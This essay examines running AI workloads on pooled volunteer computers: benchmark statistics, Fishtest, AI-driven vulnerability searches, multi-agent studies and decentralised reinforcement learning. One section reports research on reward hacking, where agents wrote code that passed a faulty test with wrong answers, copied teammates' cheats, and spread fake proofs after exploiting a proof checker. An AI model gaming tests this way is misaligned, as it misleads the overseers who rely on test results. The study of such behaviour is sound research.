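HAL's software-repair benchmark has 50 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points at a 50 percent pass rate. The three best agents scored 72, 68 and 68 percent. First and second place are two tasks apart, which is far too few to show which agent is better.

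The formula assumes that the tasks are independent in the statistical sense, which is stricter than being able to run separately. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the one from the simple formula. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The required number of questions grows with the square of this ratio:

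| Margin of error | Independent questions | Related as in RACE-H | Related as in MGSM | Related as in DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 380 | 460 | 1,400 | 3,600 |
| ±2 points | 2,400 | 2,900 | 8,500 | 22,000 |
| ±1 point | 9,600 | 11,600 | 34,000 | 89,000 |

Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that a model's score can change by more between two runs than the reported gap between two models. Repeats average out this randomness, but they don't show how the model would do on other questions. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On a 50-task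 benchmark like that, unlimited repeats would reduce the margin of error only from 14 points to 8. A large pool of computers would therefore soon run out of useful work unless somebody wrote more tasks.

### Fishtest

Stockfish is a free chess engine, the strongest that runs on ordinary processors. Its developers keep proposing small changes, most of which have so little effect that it takes tens of thousands of games to tell whether they help. Volunteers' computers play these games through Fishtest, a system Gary Linscott wrote and modeled on earlier volunteer computing projects, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish*. In *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, written when the system was introduced in 2013, mcostalba said it was meant to shorten the wait for each test and increase throughput. Spreading the games over many machines does both because each game can be played separately.

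According to Fishtest's documentation, a developer submits a change and the server queues it. The worker program on a volunteer's computer downloads a collection of chess openings, a program that manages the games, and the source code of both the current Stockfish and the changed version. It compiles both versions for that computer, plays a batch of games between them, and uploads the results.

Volunteers' computers differ greatly in speed, and a chess engine plays better when it can calculate more moves ahead. Fishtest deals with this mainly by having both versions play on the same machine, so a slow processor handicaps them equally. Engine testers can also give slower machines more thinking time. In *Testing using many computers and architectures*, AndrewGrant did this for another engine, using a speed test on each machine, but his two computers still gave very different results. He was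 playing his engine against several others and suspected that each might need its own speed test. A match between two nearly identical versions of one engine largely avoids this problem.

The server also has to guard against faulty or dishonest volunteers. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, it finds workers with unusual results by using a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from what is expected by more than chance would explain. BOINC's usual method runs every job twice, whereas this test takes almost no extra computation. It works because each worker returns many results of the same kind, and it could work for a pool that scores AI models on randomly assigned questions. A worker that cheated only slightly might escape notice, but it would have little influence on a test that many others shared.

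### When to stop a test

Fishtest decides how many games to play using a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 0 points and that it is worth 2. The points are "normalized Elo", a version of the chess rating scale that measures an engine's advantage relative to the random variation in its results. The server repeatedly calculates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, these limits give about a 5 percent chance of passing a change worth 0 points and the same chance of failing one worth 2.

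For small differences, the calculation is approximately

LLR = N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

where *N* is the number of games, *t* is the observed advantage per game divided by its standard deviation, and *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the values of *t* under the two hypotheses. One normalized Elo point is a *t* of about 0.00288.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* gives the results for a December 2025 change. The new version won 36,860 games, lost 36,390 and drew 67,870. With a draw counting as half a point, it averaged 0.00167 points per game above an even score. The standard deviation was 0.257, so *t* was 0.00649. The LLR was 141,120 × 0.00576 × (0.00649 − 0.00288), or 2.93, and the change passed.

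That standard deviation is low because Fishtest scores games in pairs. The two versions play each opening twice, once with each colour. If the opening favours White, each version may win once, and the pair counts as even. If the games were scored separately, the standard deviation would be 0.360, which would roughly double the variance and the number of games needed to establish the same advantage.

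Stopping early saves games as well. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if the change is worth exactly 0 or 2 points, and about 260,000 if it is worth 1, the hardest case to decide. The length of individual tests varies widely, as two more from February 2026 illustrate, one in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* and the other in its *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454*:

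| Change | Games played | Score of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 change, short games | 141,120 | 50.17% |
| The same change, longer games | 66,576 | 50.28% |
| Small speed-up, short games | 262,880 | 50.12% |
| New settings, very long games | 21,424 | 50.59% |

The second test of the December change shows whether the improvement lasts when the engine has more time to calculate. A second test also catches changes that passed the first by luck. For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. If all 13,000 had been worthless, about 650 would still have passed a single test with a 5 percent error rate, and about 33 would have passed two. Anyone who compares many AI models or versions of a prompt also risks choosing one that did well by luck.

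By June 2026, Fishtest had played over 10 billion games using more than 20,200 years of processor time, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*. That is about one minute per game, so a volunteer who switches off a computer mid-batch loses very little work.

A pool of volunteers' machines could test language models in much the same way. If each machine gave the same questions to two open-weight models, the organisers could compare them question by question, as Miller recommends, and stop when the difference was clear. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the estimated difference has half the variance it would have if the models answered separate sets of questions. The models would have to be small enough to fit on the volunteers' machines.

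### Closed models run on their owners' servers

Many of the models that outsiders most want to check are closed, meaning the developer has not released the weights, so a tester has to send each question over the internet to servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Volunteers could send the questions, but those servers would still do all the model's computing. The company running the servers also decides how fast to answer, what to charge and whom to serve.

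Kapoor and colleagues ran into these limits repeatedly. Their parallel tests exceeded the rates at which providers would accept requests. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, and exceeding it required special approval. Some agents that hit a rate limit failed without reporting why, and those failures would have counted as wrong answers. The team never tested Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. OpenAI and Google gave the project free credits, so this outside check depended partly on help from companies whose models it was checking. Volunteers could use their own accounts to get around some of the limits, but they would be contributing money rather than computing power, and a provider could refuse them.

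Testers can't be certain which model they are testing, either. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version the day that version was released and kept the same address for requests. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could by default send successive requests to copies of a model with different numerical precision. Testers can avoid both problems by downloading the weights, which is possible only for open models, though small numerical differences between machines may still affect the output.

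A pool can still do the work around the model. In an agent test, volunteers' machines could run the web browser, the code and the programs that check the result, while the closed model sent instructions from its own servers. They could also run an open-weight model to grade the logs. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to analyze logs, and when they checked samples of its findings by hand, they agreed with 87 to 100 percent, depending on the benchmark. A smaller model might do worse, and a log of 100,000 tokens would need a lot of memory on a home graphics card. But each log is a separate task, and people could check a sample of the grader's work.

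### Agent tests on home computers

An agent that writes and runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage anything else. HAL gives each task its own container or virtual machine, and some tasks also need a GPU. A volunteer's computer may lack the memory or disk space for this, or its owner may be unwilling to install the software. If the computer's only GPU is running the model, a task that needs a GPU has to wait or run elsewhere. Volunteers also have more reason to be cautious than they do with chess. HAL's agents sometimes used the wrong credit card to book flights in a simulated airline system, and an agent with open internet access on a home computer could do real harm through the volunteer's connection.

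Differences between machines could also distort the scores. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, even though the project controlled the machines. Home computers would probably cause more such failures, and slow ones would run out of time more often. A pool could run both models being compared on each machine, as Fishtest does. That would make the comparison fairer, but neither model's score would be comparable with one from a data centre.

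Interruptions waste more work when runs are long. An interrupted chess game wastes a minute of computing, but a volunteer who shuts down a computer two hours into an agent run loses all that work unless the software has saved both the agent's progress and the state of its sandbox. One compromise would be to rent the sandboxes and let volunteers run only an open-weight model. Only text or an occasional screenshot would then cross the internet at each step, and if a volunteer disappeared, another machine could process the conversation so far and continue.

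Some tests are also unsuitable for strangers' computers because the questions have to stay secret. If the questions become public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers. For this reason, HAL encrypts the logs it publishes to keep automated programs from collecting them. A pool could keep the answers on a central server and grade there, but the volunteers' machines would still need the questions.

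## Many separate agents: searching software for flaws

Phones, hospitals and banks depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after it, and security flaws can remain in it for years. AI agents can now find many of these flaws, so people who rely on a program can have it checked without waiting for a large company or a government to do it. Like the benchmark runs in the last section, the searches can run separately. But there are no known answers to compare the results with, so somebody has to check whether each reported flaw is real.

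A single agent run is serial. The agent reads some code, suspects a mistake, tries a test, and decides from the result what to read next. A run on another file or another program needs none of those results:

```
file A:  read ──> suspect ──> test ──> report ──┐
file B:  read ──> suspect ──> test ──> report ──┼──> remove ──> human ──> repair
file C:  read ──> suspect ──> test ──> report ──┘    repeats    review
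```

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. For the final in August 2025, the organisers prepared 48 scored tasks from 24 real programs and planted 63 flaws in them. Seven teams' systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computers and $50,000 on language models.

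Sixteen of the tasks covered a whole program and 32 covered a recent change to one. Most programs came with several harnesses, small programs that each feed input to one part of the software, so it was natural to divide the work by harness. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, had 47 harnesses. All seven systems ran fuzzing on many processors at once. Fuzzing is a standard kind of testing that tries huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones crash the program.

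The teams divided the search in different ways. Theori's system kept a list of suspected flaws and worked on each in turn, from suspicion to repair. Another team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, wrote 23 independent strategies, each a separate program. Team Atlanta, which won, ran several search methods side by side and passed promising inputs between them. It also had eight repair agents of different designs and stopped work on a flaw as soon as one produced a valid repair.

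The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 repairs. No system did nearly as well alone. The runner-up, built by the security company Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and repaired 19, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

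Reliability strongly affected the ranking. Team Atlanta scored 393 points and Trail of Bits 219, mostly because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same planted flaws and found 34 of the 63. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Fuzzing suits a pool of home computers because it needs neither a GPU nor a language model. The researchers' fuzzing took 8,906 processor-hours. Two hundred home computers with eight cores each, available half the time, would finish that in about 11 hours. A real search would take longer, since the researchers tested only the harnesses that led to a planted flaw. Language models were still important, because the contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed.

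Some of the programs were hard to handle even in the cloud. Wireshark's 47 harnesses take up about 455 megabytes each, 21 gigabytes in all, and could exhaust a machine's disk or memory. A pool could avoid this by sending each volunteer one harness, which takes well under a minute to download on a 100-megabit connection.

### What a flaw cost, and how many reports were wrong

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* counts every successful submission as a task, whether it demonstrated a flaw, repaired one, judged somebody else's bug report, or grouped these together, so a single flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. Judging by the points awarded, they had at most about 700 successful submissions, which puts the total cost at over $500 per submission. The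 $152 figure therefore probably covers only the language models. Dividing the whole $359,000 by the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw, which includes the cost of several teams finding the same flaw.

Depending on the team, between 43 and 95 percent of submissions were correct. Theori's rate was 44 percent, and the resulting penalty dropped it from second place to third.

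Checking a reported flaw often takes little work. If a system supplies an input that crashes the program, anyone can run the program on that input to confirm the crash. A pool could therefore confirm a stranger's find without repeating the search, which largely satisfies the condition that results should be easy to check. The check can still miss a real flaw. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, and systems that tried the input once discarded a correct result.

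Repairs are much harder to check. Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents a working demonstration of each planted flaw and tested the repairs automatically. Two people then reviewed the repairs that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. Using the language models cost $341, and the human review took two person-weeks.

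### Project Glasswing

The finalists kept searching after the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a far larger campaign, Project Glasswing, to find flaws in important software before attackers could. As part of it, Anthropic itself scans open-source programs, mainly with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the scan had covered more than 1,000 projects.

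The division of labour is simple. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each agent gets its own program, or its own file or module, and many such agents run in parallel. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives the results up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
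| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Although 3,225 of the reports went straight to the maintainers without an outside review, the firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and maintainers had repaired about one reported flaw in eight. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Using ten times as many machines to look for flaws would therefore mostly lengthen the queue for review and repair. A pool could help more by confirming findings, removing duplicates and testing proposed repairs, but a maintainer would still have to read the results.

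The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but this overstates their usefulness to a maintainer because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined an earlier version of the records for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. He cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where five reported findings yielded one real vulnerability. Among the findings that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In 18 cases, the flaw had been repaired before Anthropic reported it, which becomes more likely the longer findings wait in the queue.

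The dashboard doesn't give a cost per flaw, so we can't compare its costs with the contest's. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and get little of use, but his employer makes a competing tool.

Pooling machines also makes it harder to keep flaws secret. Open-source code is public, so any machine in the pool can search it, but an attacker could use a flaw that hasn't been repaired. Anthropic publishes only a digital fingerprint of each finding until the maintainer has had time to act. In a pool, the owner of the machine that found the flaw could read about it before the maintainer did. The condition about what strangers may see therefore has to cover results as well as inputs, which favours a pool of people who know each other.

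### Repeat finds and shared blind spots

Separate agents often find the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November 2026, partly because many reported findings turned out to be repeats of Anthropic's own. Removing repeats automatically can also merge distinct flaws. One program in the AI Cyber Challenge had five planted flaws that differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one.

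Anthropic tested whether agents do better if they coordinate. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search, and had them review each other's findings. It also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code. With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. However, about half of the 266 were in code that the independent agents had not been assigned. In the code that both groups searched, Anthropic judged that they used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

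Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, although 12 is more than half of what the independent agents found. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the total is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

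Half of 266 is 133, so the estimate is 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230 flaws in the code that both groups searched. Together they had found about 140 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both groups used the same model and would tend to find the same easy flaws, which lowers the estimate.

Copies of one model do behave alike in other settings. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 picked the same name for their working copy of the code. When it asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. These experiments did not involve security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence that copies overlook the same flaws. If they do, adding more copies won't help find those flaws.

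Using different models and methods should reduce this problem. The seven contest systems together found nearly twice as many planted flaws as the runner-up alone, although breakdowns account for some of the gap. A pool has an advantage here because its organiser can have volunteers run open-weight models from several developers, then send the same important file to each model.

### Are open-weight models good enough?

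The AI Cyber Challenge offers little direct evidence about open models. Two teams adapted them for it, and only one of those used them in the final, because commercial models were safer and the organisers supplied credits for them. But the commercial models that the teams used most, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well over a year old. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models by breaking the work into small, well-defined steps, and still came second. The best open-weight models of late 2026 can probably do work of that standard.

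A volunteer with one graphics card would have to use a much smaller model, whose performance on this task is hard to predict from the contest. The choice of model made a large difference in Anthropic's experiment with the shared forum, where agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws and agents running Mythos Preview found 266. Given that gap between two closed models, a pool of small open models would probably find the easier flaws and miss many others. That could still be worthwhile for programs that no large campaign has searched, particularly if the pool starts with fuzzing and uses the language model only on code that fuzzing can't reach.

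### Several agents on one task

Searching different files is a different arrangement from having several agents work on one task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the second arrangement, in a paper they later revised and extended. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents each work on the task alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
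- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out parts of the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

The study covered 260 configurations, meaning combinations of a model, a benchmark and a type of team or single agent. The nine models all came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so the more agents a team had, the fewer steps each of them could take. The results depended heavily on the task:

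| Benchmark | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft world (PlanCraft) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

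These are relative changes. On the financial tasks, the average score rose from 34.9 percent for one agent to 63.1 percent for a centralised team. These tasks divide well because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Independent agents, which never communicated, scored 57 percent higher than the single agent, so most of the gain did not require coordination.

In PlanCraft, each action changes which actions are possible next. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe takes an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that did the crafting was needed. The others used up the budget on messages, and the team's score fell by half. This is serial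 work like that in the first section, but here splitting it also makes the result worse.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how mistakes multiply within a team. Their best-known figures are an error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for a centralised team. It would be easy to read these as 17 times as many wrong answers, which is not what they mean. The researchers derived them from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that failures of coordination cause. They also define a simpler ratio:

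error ratio = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks the single agent fails

By this measure the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. Even in PlanCraft, where independent agents did worst, they failed 83.0 percent of tasks while the single agent failed 43.2 percent, a ratio of 1.9. Checking by a coordinator seems to help, but how much depends greatly on the measure used.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from features of the task, the AI model and the team. It explained about 37 percent of the variation in results left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). It was better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing. One pattern in the fit is that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. That threshold deserves some caution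 because two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, which by the formula in the last section gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points at a 50 percent pass rate.

Teams look worse when compared with several attempts by one agent instead of a single attempt. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that automatically design a team of agents for each problem or type of problem. It compared them with a majority vote over five separate answers from the same model, a technique that a later section covers. The vote generally matched or beat the automatic teams, which cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in teams. Many of the automatic teams had given several agents essentially the same role.

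To find out whether the tasks were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 financial problems that divide cleanly by investor. The vote still beat the automatic teams, but a team designed by hand did better than both with most of the models. In that team, an ordinary program gave each investor's part to its own agents, ran the parts in parallel, and compared the results at the end. This result fits the large gains that Kim and colleagues found in financial analysis, and indicates that such gains depend on somebody dividing the task properly. Some of Kim's gains might shrink if the teams were compared with a vote instead of a single agent, since Kim's independent agents never voted.

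This second study included OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which got no consistent benefit from automatic teams. One of the six methods, MAS-Orchestra, uses a coordinating model trained to assign subtasks. It often cost ten times as much as the vote and performed little or no better. An open-weight model trained from the start to direct parallel agents might divide work better than these add-on methods, but it would still have no useful subtasks to assign in a task like PlanCraft.

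Neither study is a reason to avoid dividing a search for flaws, because agents that read different programs are doing separate tasks and nobody has to join their outputs into one answer. Kim and colleagues also compared ways of spending the same amount of computing, whereas a pool adds machines that would otherwise sit idle. The results do apply within a single run, for example if an organiser wants four volunteers' computers to cooperate on repairing one flaw. On the software-repair benchmark, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

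### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work can also copy each other's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

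Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them in the record, 34 percent of the agents who saw one cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

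Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. However, the effect also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two open-weight models small enough to run on a home graphics card. Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment, where 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and shared a library of results. After one agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program, fake proofs spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak.

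In a search for flaws, the equivalent would be a report that passes the automatic check without showing a real flaw. One such report takes up about an hour of a maintainer's time, but a thousand copies could make the maintainers ignore the whole project. Keeping the runs apart limits the damage. Vaid found that after agents had seen an accepted cheat, they cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for its own comparison group.

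Agents kept apart can't share good ideas, as they could on a forum. In Anthropic's experiment, agents that shared a forum built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the company expects coordinated search to do better in the long run. So far, though, coordinated and separate agents have found about as many flaws per token in the same code, so a pool of strangers' computers would lose little by keeping its agents apart. A central server could hand out the files, rerun each reported crash on a clean copy of the program, and remove the repeats, without showing any agent what another had submitted.

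## Generating training data on strangers' machines: INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2

The workloads so far all use a finished model. People who want to match a powerful developer, and not only check it, also have to train models. Training is harder to spread out because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Reinforcement learning, a method used to improve a model's reasoning, is a partial exception. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each scored attempt is called a rollout. Any machine with a copy of the model can produce rollouts without waiting for the others, and only the update has to combine them.

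Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs from many owners, ran two projects in 2025 that generated training data on contributors' machines. In INTELLECT-2, those machines produced rollouts while a central GPU cluster updated the model. In SYNTHETIC-2, they generated solutions to problems for others to train on, and the project didn't update a model.

### One training cycle

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it 285,000 problems, about nine in ten of them in mathematics and the rest in programming, with answers that a program could check. Each cycle went as follows:

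1. The central cluster sent the latest weights to relay servers, and the contributors' machines downloaded them from there. The weights took up 62 gigabytes and needed 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines.
2. Each machine produced rollouts. A formula based on the machine's address, the cycle number and its earlier uploads determined which problems it got, so owners couldn't pick easy ones.
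3. Validators, which were computers that Prime Intellect trusted, checked a sample of the uploads, usually within a minute. If a file failed, they rejected it and expelled the machine that had sent it.
4. Once the cluster had 4,096 accepted rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, it used them to update the model and sent out the new weights.

In a run with fairly short answers, enough accepted rollouts came in within about 22 minutes of the weights arriving, and the update took another 22. If the stages had run one after another, each cycle would have taken 58 minutes, and the cluster would have been idle for 36 of them. Jaghouar and colleagues avoided most of the idle time by overlapping the stages.

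The method learns by comparing the 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of such a useless group is

*p*¹⁶ + (1 − *p*)¹⁶

which is 44 percent when *p* is 0.95 and almost zero when *p* is 0.5. The researchers therefore removed problems that were too easy or too hard beforehand, and had the pool keep producing rollouts until it had a full batch of useful groups. This extra work fell on the contributors' machines, which did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

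By that figure, about 82 percent of the computation could run in parallel. If the cluster stays the same size, adding contributors can make the run at most 5.5 times as fast as the cluster alone, according to Amdahl's law. The real limit is probably higher, because generating tokens one at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than training does.

### Working from old weights

Because the stages overlap, the rollouts come from an out-of-date copy of the model. Suppose the cluster has just finished version 3 and the relays have only begun to send it. The available rollouts come from version 1, which the contributors' machines were using while version 2 was on its way. The cluster uses these rollouts to update version 3. This usually works, because a correct solution from a slightly older model is still correct. But if the two versions differ a lot, training corrects the model for outputs it would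 no longer produce.

It is unclear how old the weights can be before learning suffers. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues found that the model learned as well with delays of up to four steps as with no delay. That test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens, so it is weak evidence for larger models. It also did not find the delay at which learning suffers. They used a delay of two steps in the main run. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuroraRL* that a delay of several steps makes the trained model worse, and their own system allows a delay of only one step.

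Slow downloads make the delay longer. INTELLECT-2's weights travelled at about 590 megabits a second on average. A 100-megabit home connection would have taken 83 minutes to download each new version, and the cluster would have moved on to later versions by then.

Ruan and colleagues shrank these downloads by sending only the weights whose stored values had changed. Reinforcement learning changes each weight by a tiny amount, and the 16-bit numbers that machines use to produce rollouts are too coarse to register most of the changes. In the models they examined, only about 1 to 3 percent of the stored weights differed after one step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, their method cut the data by a factor of 79, and the receiving machine ended up with exactly the same weights as after a full download. If the same factor held for INTELLECT-2, each new version would be about 0.8 gigabytes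 and take roughly a minute to download on the home connection. A machine that missed a few versions would still have little to download, since Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that over 98 percent of weights stayed the same across as many as eight steps.

Pluralis, another company working on dispersed training, tried this method on home computers in July 2026. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how 14 Macs in four countries produced rollouts for a single B200 data-centre GPU. The model had 8.3 billion parameters and took up 9 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. A new version came out about every ten minutes, and the typical download was 82 megabytes, which takes seven seconds at 100 megabits a second. The trainer discarded rollouts more than three versions old. Those it used were usually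 about two versions old, and about half of that delay arose after they reached the trainer, where they waited in a queue or were used again.

### Why the update stays in one place

Machines that jointly update a model must exchange far more data than machines that produce rollouts. A rollout of 4,000 tokens is perhaps 16 kilobytes of text. In an ordinary shared update, each machine uses some of the rollouts to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust every weight, and the machines must average their gradients before any of them can take the next step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes a number, and INTELLECT-2 took eight such steps per cycle. Sending the gradients alone would occupy a 100-megabit connection for over 11 hours per cycle. Newer methods let machines train separately for longer before they compare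 results, which can cut the exchange by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Clark's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that Covenant AI used such methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters from scratch, but its roughly 20 participants each had eight B200 GPUs, which makes them small data centres rather than home computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest earlier models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than centralised ones.

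### What the projects produced

INTELLECT-2 scored higher on the training problems as the run went on, but it improved only slightly on other tests. The table gives the percentages that Jaghouar and colleagues reported.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 (AIME24) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 (AIME25) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
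| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. They also tried to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a length set by the user, but it didn't learn to do so reliably. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but say it is unclear whether the dispersed training was the cause. The project showed that the cycle works with strangers' machines, but gave little evidence that it produced a better model.

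SYNTHETIC-2 was a simpler job than INTELLECT-2 and ran on a larger pool of machines. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs produced four million reasoning traces, or written-out solutions, in three days. That is at most 81 seconds of one GPU's time per trace. The company didn't give the number of contributors. Of the GPUs, 736 were in servers with eight data-centre GPUs each, and the rest included many gaming cards. According to the company's launch post, *SYNTHETIC-2*, contributors who didn't own a machine could rent GPUs from the company and lend them to the project.

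Each trace was independent of the others, and the models didn't change, so there were no new weights to send out. The hardest problems went to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model so large that some contributors' machines had to share one copy (covered in a later section). Three smaller models attempted every problem that a program could check, and their results showed how hard each problem was. A later training run can use these ratings to skip problems that would produce useless groups, so a pool can do some of the reinforcement learning work before the first cycle begins.

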